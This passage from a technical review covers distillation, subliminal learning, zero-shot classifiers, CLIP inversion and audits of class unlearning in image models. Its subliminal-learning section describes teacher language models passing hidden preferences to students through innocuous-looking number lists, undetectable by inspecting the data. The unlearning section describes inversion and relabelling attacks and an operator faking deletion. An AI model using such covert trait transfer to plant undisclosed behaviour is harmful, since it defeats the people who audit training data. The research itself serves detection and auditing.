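| Random noise | 69.3% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Galaxies (Hubble telescope) | 88.2% | 39.7% | not tested |
| Bridge | 92.2% | 57.9% | 40.0% |
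| City | 93.1% | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% | not tested |

Students trained on noise scored 0.1% on ImageNet, the same as guessing, but did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. Images with more detail generally worked better for training. This suggests that the student needs patches with the edges and textures of real scenes, in enough combinations to show the differences between the teacher's classes.

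The student still reached 43.8% on ImageNet when it received only the teacher's most probable class for each patch instead of soft labels. A patch of a city street could then be labelled "panda", so the class was missing from the images but not from the labels, unlike the omitted 3. With full soft labels, how well the student recognised a class had no visible relation to how often the teacher ranked that class first. Nine of the ten classes on which a student fell furthest behind the teacher, by 20 to 34 percentage points, were dog breeds. Telling breeds apart may need details that no patch of the city photograph contained.

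Asano and Saeed also computed class visualisations, using the software that goes with the Fourier method. They show visualisations of four classes from a student trained on the city photograph, next to those from a network trained normally on ImageNet. The student's pictures for "panda" and "lifeboat" were clear and closely resembled the normal network's, although the student had never trained on an image of either.

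The pictures show that the student's panda score responds to the look of the animal. The accuracy figures could not show this, because the student might have recognised only the bamboo around the pandas. Like the dumbbell's arm, the panda in the pictures must have come from the student, which can only have learned it from the teacher. The resemblance also suggests that the student relies on much the same visual evidence as a normally trained network, so it may also have inherited the teacher's spurious features.

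However, Asano and Saeed compared the pictures only by eye and on few classes. The examples in their appendix come from a student with an accuracy of 55.5%, not from the one that reached 69.0%. They don't report whether people could name the classes from the student's pictures, or match each picture to its counterpart from the normal network. Pictures from the student trained on noise would have helped too, by showing how much structure the method produces when a network has learned nothing about the classes.

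### Labels that the teacher memorised

Distillation can also transmit information that has no visual pattern. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) generated random lists of numbers, gave each a random class, and trained a teacher until it had memorised them all. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the lists and tested it on the rest. Since the classes were random, the student could do better than guessing only if the soft labels contained information about the lists it had never seen.

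For a linear teacher with two classes, we can calculate when this happens. Suppose each list has 1,600 numbers and the teacher has memorised 2,000 lists. This is possible because a linear classifier can memorise random labels for up to about twice as many lists as it has weights. The student receives the teacher's exact scores for 80% of the lists, which gives it 1,600 equations for 1,600 unknown weights. It can therefore recover the teacher's weights exactly and give the right class for the other 400 lists. In the experiment, accuracy on the missing lists passed 99% at about 2,016 memorised lists, very close to the predicted 2,000.

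Behrens and Zdeborová also tested where a student gets its information about a missing class, using networks with one hidden layer and 100 classes. When they removed every example of one class from the student's training data, the student still recognised that class's memorised examples well. In another run, they kept the examples but set the class's probability to zero in the soft labels of all the other classes. Accuracy on held-out examples of that class then dropped sharply, while the other classes were almost unaffected. So the student had learned the class mainly from the small probabilities attached to examples of other classes. The same test would be easy to run on the omitted 3 by deleting the teacher's probability for "3" from every soft label.

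These experiments used only synthetic data. In one, a version of the language model GPT-2 memorised randomly assigned classes for 6,000 number sequences. A student trained on this model's soft labels for 80% of the sequences classified 65% of the others correctly, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. Behrens and Zdeborová leave open how far this result applies to natural data. If it does apply, a student's correct detection in a particular photograph might come from the teacher's memory of that photograph. A class visualisation would be unlikely to reveal this, because memorised exceptions may share no feature that a picture could show.

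### Learning digits from outputs that stand for nothing

In the experiments with soft labels, the student received probabilities for the class it went on to recognise, but in *subliminal learning* it does not receive even those. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated an experiment that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The network has 13 outputs: ten for the digits and three spare ones that stand for no class.

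1. The teacher and the student start with identical random weights.
2. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits, using only its ten digit outputs. Its spare outputs change as well, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
3. The student learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It never receives a picture of a digit, a label, or the teacher's score for any digit.

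Over 100 runs, the student then classified an average of 55% of the test digits correctly, ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%. Every digit was an unseen class for this student. The weights that turn its last hidden layer into digit scores never changed from their random initial values, so it must have learned to recognise digits in the hidden layers that both sets of outputs share.

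Some algebra shows why the initial weights matter. Let $d$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $A$ contain the derivatives of the spare outputs with respect to the weights. If $d$ is small, the teacher's spare outputs differ from the student's by about $Ad$. One gradient step on the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta A^\top A d$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is

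$$d \cdot \eta A^\top A d = \eta\,\lVert Ad \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher. With two weights, for instance, let $d = (3, -1)$ and let one spare output have the derivatives (1, 2). The spare outputs then differ by 3 − 2 = 1, and the student's weights change by $\eta$(1, 2). This change looks quite unlike (3, −1), but the dot product is $\eta$, which is positive. If the student had started from other weights, the difference in spare outputs would mostly reflect the different starting points, and the argument would fail.

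Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar result for the digit scores themselves. If each network takes one small step, the student's digit scores change by

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \nabla_z \ell$$

where $\eta_T$ is the teacher's step size and $-\nabla_z \ell$ is the change in scores that would reduce the teacher's classification error fastest. The matrix $M$ describes how strongly the digit outputs and the spare outputs are linked through the hidden layers. Multiplying by $MM^\top$ can weaken or distort the change but never reverse it.

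The formula also suggests that more spare outputs help because the rank of $MM^\top$, the number of independent directions it lets through, cannot exceed the number of spare outputs. Noise works better than real images because it varies in every direction and so activates more of the hidden features that digits use. Experiments by Li and colleagues supported both predictions and confirmed that the student needs the teacher's initial weights.

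The one-step argument doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving in the right direction over the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the direction of each step with the direction that would reduce the error on digits. The two agreed slightly on 78% of the steps, but the average cosine between them was only 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular. When the researchers removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The student's ability had evidently built up from these small agreements over many steps.

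The effect also depends on how far the teacher has moved from the starting point it shares with the student. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) found, in both ordinary and quantum networks, that the student's accuracy on MNIST rises as the teacher trains, then falls once the teacher's weights have changed too much.

Researchers have proposed other explanations for language models, where a student can pick up a teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers the teacher generated. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it generates the numbers. On this view, another network can interpret the traces the teacher leaves in the numbers only if the two have nearly the same internal structure, which requires the same initial weights. In Blank, Bhatia and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*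 (2026), the student mainly learns to add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its hidden representation. That mechanism doesn't explain the digit results, because an MNIST student that can adjust only its biases stays near 10% accuracy.

In cybertronai's reproduction of the omitted-3 experiment, however, the teacher and student had different sizes and different initial weights, so the student must have learned about 3s from the meaning of the soft labels. But developers often start a student from its teacher's weights, or from weights derived from them. Such a student might have learned a class even if its training data contained no images, labels or scores for that class.

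### A hidden preference in an image generator

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (November 2026) used an image generator to show what a student model had learned. They started from Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. They instructed one copy, the teacher, to love cats and had it write 100,000 lists of numbers, then trained another copy, the student, on those lists. They repeated this for other animals, and for colours, patterns and art styles.

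Qwen3-VL is also the text encoder of Qwen-Image, a diffusion model that generates a picture from the encoder's hidden representation of a prompt. Amjith and colleagues replaced only this encoder with the student, so any difference in the pictures came from the student's altered representation. A decoder shows changes in a classifier's features in much the same way.

With the cat student, the generator drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." With the owl student, it drew owls 7.9 points more often for "A creature of the night." In a separate test with five training runs, cat and owl students produced their animal more often than control students in every run, by an average of 8.3 points. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without a preference.

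This model could already recognise and describe cats before it trained on the numbers, so cats were not an unseen class for it. The training only made it more likely to produce them, which also affected how it interpreted photographs. When Amjith and colleagues showed student models a photograph of one animal gradually fading into another, the students tended to name their preferred animal earlier than students with other preferences did. A tendency like this could cause a false alarm on an ambiguous photograph, and a person inspecting the training data would find nothing to explain it.

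Many of the changes did not appear in the generator's images. Colours and art styles appeared at most 0.8 points more often, although the hidden representations of colour students had shifted about as much as those of animal students. Amjith and colleagues say this is because much of the shift is a constant added to every word of the prompt. Such a shift can change which animal the generator draws, but the colour of a dress depends mainly on the representation of the word "dress".

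Amjith and colleagues found the colours with a different method, comparing the changes in each student's weights with the original model's representations of 12,688 English words. The student's own animal or colour ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. So a trait may be present in the network even when a picture doesn't show it.

The pictures also did not reliably show the teacher's attitude. Students of a teacher instructed to hate cats made the generator draw more cats too, though the increase was smaller.

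### A teacher or stray images?

If a network recognises a class that its developers believe they left out of its training images, it may have learned the class from a teacher network or from a few images they overlooked. A low bias for the class would not show which, because a class with 20 images among 50,000 would probably also have a low bias.

A class visualisation might help show whether a network learned the class from a teacher or from a few stray images, because the two sources should leave different details in the picture. A student that learned from a teacher should share the teacher's associations, so if the teacher's picture of a dumbbell includes an arm, the student's probably will too. A network that learned from stray images should reproduce whatever those images share, such as a background or a watermark, which the teacher's picture would lack.

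Someone could test this by putting a white dot in one corner of every 3, where the other digits are always black, and training a teacher on all ten digits. They would then train a student on the teacher's soft labels without any 3s, and another network on ordinary labels with 20 dotted 3s left in. The dot should appear in the pictures of a 3 produced from the teacher and from the network trained on 20 dotted 3s, but not in the student's. In a fully connected network, a pixel that is zero in every training image never changes the weights attached to it, so the student cannot have learned anything about the dot. The prediction is less certain for convolutional networks, which apply the same filters everywhere. It would take several training runs of each kind to tell real differences from chance variation between pictures.

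If the developers still have the training data, they can also retrain the network on ordinary labels without the teacher. If the retrained network still recognises the class, stray images are the likely source. This test is more direct than a visualisation, but it may be too expensive for a large network.

Asano and Saeed's panda pictures closely resemble each other, as one would expect if a student shares its teacher's associations. But Asano and Saeed had no network trained on a few stray pandas for comparison, and Hinton and colleagues had no equivalent network for the omitted 3. It is unclear whether anyone has made this comparison since.

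## What does a model associate with a class defined only by words?

A zero-shot classifier gets information about a new class from a list of attributes or just the class name, not from a teacher's outputs. A program converts these words into numbers, and researchers can compute a picture from the numbers to see what the classifier associates with the class.

### From attributes to predicted features

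*Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) describes a system that recognises animals without training on any images of them. It uses an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with different animals. In a simple version, a program trains one classifier per attribute on photographs of familiar animals. Given a photograph of a new animal, it then chooses the animal whose attributes in the table best match the classifiers' predictions.

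Suppose the attribute classifiers give a photograph probabilities of 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.1 for claws. A zebra has stripes and hooves but no claws, so its score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.65. A tiger has stripes and claws but no hooves, so its score is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. The program labels the photograph a zebra, although its training data included no zebras.

The new class inherits any errors in its attribute classifiers. If the classifier for hooves responds partly to grass, so will the score for "zebra". Changpinyo, Chao and Sha (2016), in *Predicting Visual Exemplars of Unseen Classes for Zero-Shot Learning*, mention other problems. Some attributes tend to occur together, such as "brown" and "wooden", and a word like "fluffy" may describe different things in an animal and a towel.

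Changpinyo and colleagues' own method predicts the features of a new class directly. It averages the features of each familiar class to find its centre, learns a function from class descriptions to these centres, and applies the function to the description of the new class. A photograph gets the label of the nearest predicted centre. With attributes as descriptions, one version reached an accuracy of 76.5% on ten unseen kinds of animal. On 20,345 unseen ImageNet classes it reached only 1.8%, compared with 0.005% for guessing. The descriptions in this test were word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program derived from how words occur in Wikipedia. Having far more classes explains part of the drop, but they also point out that such vectors contain little information about what things look like.

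### Pictures of synthetic features

A single centre cannot represent the variety within a class. *f-VAEGAN-D2* (Xian, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) therefore trains a generator to produce many different sets of features for the same class. The generator takes the class description and a list of random numbers, and outputs 2,048 features like those the ResNet-101 network computes from a photograph. It learns from familiar classes to reconstruct real features from a compressed version and to produce features that a second network cannot tell from real ones. It then generates features for the unseen classes, and an ordinary softmax classifier trains on them as if they came from photographs.

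On a collection of flower photographs, this classifier was right 67.7% of the time when it chose only among unseen flowers. Its accuracy on those flowers fell to 56.8% when familiar flowers were also possible answers. In another version, the generator also trained on unlabelled photographs of the unseen flowers, so they were no longer strictly unseen, and accuracy on the first test rose to 89.1%. Even without those photographs, the generator had detailed visual information, because the flower descriptions came from a collection with ten sentences about each photograph.

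Xian and colleagues then trained a decoder to turn features into pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The pictures from synthetic features of unseen flowers had roughly the right colours and sometimes showed petals and stamens. They looked about as good as pictures from real features, though some lacked detail (balloon flower) or had the wrong colours (sweet pea). Xian and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not measure how recognisable they were.

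The decoder was trained on real photographs of all 102 flower classes, including the unseen ones. The right colours are still evidence that the synthetic features were close to real ones, since those features were the decoder's only input. But the stamens could have come from the decoder's training, as the colour of grass did with the HOG decoder. Training the decoder only on the seen classes would have made the test stricter.

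### Class names as classifiers

Most later work on zero-shot classification uses CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Its training data was 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a second network does the same for a text. Each training step takes 32,768 pairs and adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding points in a similar direction to its own text's embedding and away from those of the other texts.

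To build a classifier, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a boxer." *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the class score as

$$s_c(x) = 100\,\frac{E_{\mathrm{im}}(x)\cdot E_{\mathrm{lang}}(c)}{\lVert E_{\mathrm{im}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_{\mathrm{lang}}(c)\rVert}$$

where $E_{\mathrm{im}}(x)$ is the embedding of the image and $E_{\mathrm{lang}}(c)$ that of the phrase. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because of the factor of 100, small differences in angle matter a lot. If the cosine is 0.30 for one class and 0.27 for another, the scores are 30 and 27, which makes the first class $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable.

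As Radford and colleagues point out, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text network. It classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, about as many as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. But CLIP must have seen pictures of most of the classes during training, because Radford and colleagues collected its training pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, and these included all entries of WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its categories. CLIP is "zero-shot" here only in the sense that it had no labelled examples from ImageNet.

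Names can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the crane that is a bird and another for the crane that is a machine, and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. Adding context to the phrase, such as "a type of pet", helps. On ImageNet, averaging the embeddings of 80 phrases for each class raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single standard phrase.

### Inverting CLIP

Since any phrase can define a class, researchers can compute a class visualisation for any phrase. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, used regularised gradient ascent, with the cosine in place of an ordinary class score:

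$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(\cos(V(A(x)),\, T(p)) - R(x)\big)$$

Here $V$ and $T$ are the image and text networks, $p$ is the phrase, $A$ is a random change of position, size or colour, sometimes with added noise, and $R$ combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values. The search starts from noise at 64 by 64 pixels and enlarges the image twice during its 3,400 steps.

The pictures often combined ideas that rarely occur together. The picture for "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" fitted the whole description. The model was less reliable at showing how things relate to each other. For "A big dog chasing a small kitten", the picture showed a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues think CLIP treats a phrase more like a set of separate words than a sentence, which agrees with earlier findings that shuffling the words hardly changes the score.

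To study gender, they computed 100 pictures for each of several phrases and had a second CLIP model classify each picture as showing a man or a woman. It classified 98 of the pictures for "A successful student in university" as showing a man. It classified all the pictures for a nurse, a kindergarten teacher and a midwife as showing women, and at least 97 of the pictures for each of a firefighter, a construction worker and a mechanic as showing men. When the phrase specified the gender, the pictures almost always matched it.

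These percentages do not measure how strong the associations are. The search looks for the highest similarity, so even a slight preference for men could produce a picture of a man in nearly every run. The phrases about high-paying jobs, low-paying jobs and criminals also produced men at least 96% of the time, so the result for the successful student may have little to do with success. The second model could only label each picture "man" or "woman", even if it showed neither clearly.

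Some phrases with no sexual content produced sexual images. Kazemi and colleagues computed 100 pictures for each of nine celebrities' names and ran an automatic safety checker on them. The checker flagged at least 60 pictures for each of four names, and between 7 and 22 for each of the four male actors. They repeated the test on two other CLIP models of the same design, trained on public collections of captioned images. The table gives the share of pictures flagged across all nine names.

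| Training images | Flagged pictures |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 43% |
| LAION-400M (400 million pairs) | 25% |
| LAION-2B (2 billion pairs) | 14% |

The search method and the checker were the same each time, so the differences most likely come from the training images. For one actress, there is also evidence that does not depend on a computed picture. The embedding of her name was close to the embeddings of many sexual words.

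The phrase "A beautiful landscape" also led to flagged pictures, but here the words closest to the phrase's embedding were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains". Offensive words were close only to the embedding of the finished picture. A high cosine with the phrase constrains the picture's embedding in just one direction, so the picture can end up with content unrelated to the phrase. Kazemi and colleagues caution that the content of these pictures may not affect how CLIP classifies photographs.

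They also compared CLIP models trained on 12, 15 and 400 million image-text pairs, and the models trained on the two smaller collections produced poor pictures. They suspect this is because those models were trained on fewer images, but the collections also differed in content, and they compared the pictures only by eye.

### Adjusting coarse and fine detail together

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got clear pictures from CLIP by building the image from layers of different resolution, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

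$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}(P_r)\Big)$$

Each $P_r$ is an image of $r$ by $r$ pixels, which the program enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The function tanh keeps the final pixel values between 0 and 1. The program adjusts all the layers at once.

A two-pixel image shows why this suppresses noise. Let each pixel be the sum of its own number and a number that both share. If the gradient of the score is (3, 1) for the two pixels, it is 3 + 1 = 4 for the shared number. Each pixel receives both its own change and the shared one, so a step changes the pixels in proportion to (7, 5) instead of (3, 1). The average change triples from 2 to 6, but the difference between the two changes is still 2. In a full-size image, the coarse layers add up gradients over thousands of pixels, so broad shapes and colours change much faster than fine noise.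 Like smoothing the gradient, this changes only the path of the search, because the finest layer could still represent any image, including static.

Fort and Whitaker also shifted the image at random, added noise to it, and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models. Maximising the similarity directly gave static, and adding these measures without the layers gave only vague structure. Combining the measures with the layers produced recognisable volcanoes, city scenes and national flags within 100 steps. The strength of detail at different scales also matched that of natural photographs, although the method did not require this.

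The search tended to write the phrase into the picture. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker subtracted a fraction of the picture's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Written words can evidently raise CLIP's score for an object, so a sign with the word "volcano" might cause a false alarm.

Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks trained only to recognise or match images contain much of the information needed to generate them, and that this is probably true of all such networks. Their pictures support this for CLIP, because they used no image generator, so the plume above a volcano must have come from the CLIP models. The evidence for other networks is thin, since nearly all the experiments used CLIP and Fort and Whitaker judged the results by eye. They also found that some CLIP models produced bad pictures for no obvious reason, so a bad picture does not prove that the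 model lacks an association. To explain a detection by one model, it would be better to use that model alone and leave out the phrases they added to make the pictures more attractive.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

The best match for a class name may look entirely correct even if the classifier also accepts things that it should reject. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, therefore searched for images on which two classifiers disagree:

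$$\max_x \; p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a zero-shot CLIP classifier gives to class $y$, and $p_g(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Both classifiers choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The search takes place inside Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that draws pictures from text. Augustin and colleagues removed all randomness from the denoising steps, so the picture depends only on the starting noise and the numbers that represent the text. The program can then trace the gradient from the two classifiers back to these inputs. For the class "steel arch bridge", it works as follows:

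1. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the prompt "a photograph of a steel arch bridge".
2. Both classifiers compute the probability of "steel arch bridge" for 16 random crops of the picture with a little added noise, and the program averages the results.
3. The program changes the starting noise and the numbers for the text so as to raise CLIP's probability and lower ConvNeXt's.
4. After 15 rounds, the picture shows an arch bridge made of stone. CLIP reports a steel arch bridge with high probability, and ConvNeXt does not.

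CLIP is wrong here because a stone arch bridge belongs to another ImageNet class, "viaduct". Augustin and colleagues suggest that the picture matches the "arch bridge" part of the name, and that this is enough for a high similarity to the whole name.

They confirmed the error on real photographs. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images, for "an image of an arch bridge" and found many photographs on which CLIP made the same mistake. The search tool itself uses CLIP embeddings, so it is more likely to return photographs that CLIP places close to the phrase. This check shows that the error occurs, but not how often. ImageNet's test photographs give a better estimate, with CLIP classifying seven of the 50 viaducts (14%) as steel arch bridges.

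To see what separated the two classes for CLIP, Augustin and colleagues altered misclassified photographs until CLIP classified them as viaducts, while penalising changes to the background. In one case, the probability of "viaduct" rose from 0.18 to 0.99. The edits mainly changed the shape of the arch, so CLIP seems to distinguish the classes by shape, and it misclassifies narrow stone bridges. The missing word "steel" may therefore explain only part of the error. The error may also depend on the list of classes, because the search maximised a probability rather than a class score. An easy test would be to add "stone arch bridge" to the list and check whether CLIP assigns the viaducts to it.

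The search found similar errors for three other classes.

| Class name | What CLIP also accepted | Check on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | Many showed the error |
| Waffle iron | Waffles without an iron | Error confirmed, but ConvNeXt also accepted some waffles |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space | Only a few fitting images |

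A classifier can associate waffles with waffle irons for two different reasons. For CLIP, Augustin and colleagues attribute the association to the class name, which contains the word "waffle". For ConvNeXt, which never received the name, they think ImageNet's photographs of waffle irons often include waffles. A picture of a waffle computed from either classifier would not show which explanation applies.

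Augustin and colleagues also used the method on ordinary classifiers. In one experiment, they took a picture of a fireboat and increased a feature component that Neuhaus and colleagues had linked to the class "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the classifier labelled the picture a great white shark, although the boat was still visible and nothing looked like a shark. As with the car in the sea, water was enough to cause a false positive, but this experiment also identified what about the water mattered.

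### Could the image generator have supplied the error?

Stable Diffusion also learned from captioned images, and it encodes its prompts with a CLIP text network. It might itself confuse waffles with waffle irons, or steel bridges with stone ones. The stone bridge in the picture could then come from Stable Diffusion's association rather than the classifier's.

The origin of the picture matters little to the false detection itself. CLIP gave the wrong class a high probability for generated images and also for real photographs, in which the generator had no part. The result on real photographs is the strongest answer that Augustin and colleagues have. They also replaced ConvNeXt with a vision transformer and found much the same errors. This rules out a peculiarity of ConvNeXt as the cause, but not one of Stable Diffusion, because both searches used Stable Diffusion.

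The CLIP classifier was trained on LAION-2B, which is part of LAION-5B, so some of the photographs from LAION-5B may have been among its training images. These photographs are therefore not a fully independent check. The viaducts from ImageNet are better evidence. The objection is harder to dismiss for the space bar, for which the search tool returned only a few suitable images. Direct Ascent Synthesis could show whether CLIP alone leads to a picture of outer space, but Fort and Whitaker did not try the phrase "space bar".

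Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their search could also miss a classifier's weakness if the generator, Stable Diffusion, cannot draw the images that would reveal it. In one failed example, they tried to change a photograph to show a Clumber, a breed of spaniel. Stable Diffusion did not associate the word with a dog and drew a person instead. The search restored the background but never produced the dog. The method is therefore likely to work worst for rare classes, where the classifier may have little information beyond the name.

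## Can a visualisation show that a class has been removed from a model?

When developers delete a class from a model, they know the model trained on images of it, and they need to find out whether anything from that training remains. The deletion request may come from a person with a legal right to erasure. A face recognition system can treat each person as a class, so a user who leaves the service is asking the operator to delete a class.

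The goal of class unlearning is to produce a model that matches one retrained from scratch on the remaining classes. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so most methods alter the existing model to approximate the retrained one.

Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, define a strong and a weak form of this goal. Training involves chance, so they compare probability distributions instead of single models. The strong form requires the altered model's parameters to have the same distribution as those of models retrained without the class, while the weak form requires this only of the class scores. They point out that a dishonest operator could meet the weak form by training a new model without the class and using it for every answer, while secretly keeping the old one.

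A class visualisation can test only the weak form, because the search uses only the model's output and how that output changes with the image. Two models that give every image the same class scores have the same best image for each class, even if their hidden layers differ.

### Zero accuracy with the features intact

Suppose a developer deletes "airplane" by lowering its bias until the model never predicts that class. As with the omitted 3, this changes neither the hidden representation nor the class visualisation, so one could tell from the picture that the deletion was superficial.

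Suppose the developer instead sets all the last-layer weights for "airplane" to zero. The airplane score is then the same for every image, so its gradient is zero and the search never moves from its starting point. The visualisation no longer shows an airplane, but the hidden representation is again unchanged.

Researchers test the hidden representation directly with a *linear probe*. They freeze the model, compute its features for labelled images of all classes, including the deleted one, and train a new linear classifier on those features. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) compared the model's accuracy on the deleted class with the probe's, using CIFAR-10. After deletion with a method called SCRUB, the model's accuracy was 0% and the probe's was 74.8%. With another method, UNSIR, the figures were 0.5% and 85.3%.

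A probe's accuracy should also be compared with its accuracy on a model retrained without the class. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A probe recognised 98.2% of the deleted class's images before deletion and 45.1% in a model retrained without the class, whereas guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Several deletion methods reduced the model's own accuracy on the class to zero but still left the class easy for a probe to recognise.

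Sometimes even the outputs show that a class was not fully removed. A model retrained without images of trucks would presumably classify many trucks as automobiles. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that existing unlearning methods lower the probability of the deleted class but do not reproduce how a retrained model divides the probability among similar classes. A test based on the nearest class can detect this difference.

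### Looking for the deleted digit

Privacy researchers were already using images in 2020 to check whether a class had been deleted from a model. They call the procedure a *model inversion attack*, but it is a class visualisation. The attacker optimises an image to maximise the probability of the deleted class, without starting from the features of a photograph. They judge the class to be removed if this produces a random pattern, and not if it produces a recognisable image.

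Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST and deleted the digit 3 in three ways.

| Method of deletion | Pictures computed for "3" |
|---|---|
| Continue training without any 3s | Still somewhat recognisable after 10 rounds |
| Continue training with random wrong labels on the 3s | No useful information almost immediately |
| Subtract the parameter changes from every training batch that contained a 3 | Dark and jumbled, with a hint of the shape; almost unrecognisable after 5 to 10 more rounds without 3s |

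Each search started from slightly different noise, so Graves and colleagues ran several and kept the pictures that looked most like a 3. Selecting pictures this way makes the test harder to pass, but a faint resemblance is less convincing because the people choosing knew which digit to look for. They judged the pictures by eye because they had found no good way to measure how recognisable they were. They also warn that such attacks do not measure how much information a model has kept.

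Their experiment did not include a model retrained from scratch. *Towards Efficient Target-Level Machine Unlearning Based on Essential Graph* (2024) added one, again with ResNet-18 and the digit 3. The retrained model gave dark, jumbled images, and so did a model from which the researchers had removed the parameters most important for the 3. In *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (2025), a review of attacks on unlearning, Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues report a similar result from Chundawat and colleagues. Inversion succeeded on the original model but gave random patterns on the retrained and unlearned ones.

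So the test does separate original models from retrained ones, at least on simple images, but it can still pass a model whose features have not changed. Baumhauer and colleagues tried it on a small network that recognised four people. Removing one person's output barely affected the reconstruction of the face, although it is unclear how the search could target a class without an output. Their own method, which did spoil the reconstruction, multiplies the last layer's weights by a matrix chosen so that images of the deleted class get scores like those from a retrained model. It leaves every earlier layer unchanged, so a probe on those layers would work exactly as well as before the deletion.

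### Noise that identifies the missing class

The test also relies on the search producing a recognisable picture when the class is still there. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, found that the computed images often looked like near-random noise even for classes that nobody had deleted. They tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Graves and colleagues had obtained recognisable 3s from a ResNet-18, so success evidently depends on the details of the search and the training images.

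But the model's response to the noise was informative. For a class that remained, the search usually found a pattern to which the model gave a high probability. For a deleted class, the highest probability was much lower. Zheng and colleagues used this to work out which class was missing. They computed a pattern for each class from several random starts, kept the best one, and recorded the model's highest probability for it. They then flagged every class whose value fell below

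$$\theta = \mu - \alpha\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values over all classes, and $\alpha$ is an adjustable constant.

With one deleted class, this rule correctly sorted 98.5% of classes into deleted and remaining, averaged over the four collections and five ways of deleting. If one class in ten is missing, always answering "not deleted" is right 90% of the time, so the 50% baseline for guessing that Zheng and colleagues use is too low. The rule still easily beats 90%, but a second version, which had access to the model's probabilities but not its gradients, reached only 77.8%.

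With three classes deleted, the figure for the first version fell to 91%, against 70% for the constant answer. On SVHN it collapsed once more than four classes were deleted. The rule itself may explain this. If all remaining classes have one value, all deleted classes have a lower one, and $\alpha$ is 1, then the lower value falls below $\theta$ only when fewer than half the classes are deleted, which means at most four out of ten.

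The method worked just as well on retrained models, sorting 99.8% of classes correctly. A low probability therefore shows that the model has no working output for the class, not that it retains a trace of the deleted images, since a retrained model has none. The retrained MNIST models are puzzling because they still recognised 28% of the deleted digits on average. Training on ordinary labels should have pushed that close to zero, as it did for the other three collections, so these models may not be a reliable reference.

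### Bringing a class back without any images

If a class's features still form a compact group, restoring its output may take very little. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) introduced an attack that does this with a few real images of the deleted class. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, managed without any images. Their *source-free relearning audit* needs only the altered model and the name of the deleted class:

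1. Generate random lists of numbers, each as long as the model's last hidden representation, and let the last layer classify them.
2. For each remaining class, keep the lists that the last layer assigns to it most confidently, labelled with that class.
3. For each remaining class, also take the lists assigned to it least confidently, and relabel them as the deleted class.
4. Retrain only the last layer on these synthetic features, then test the model on real photographs.

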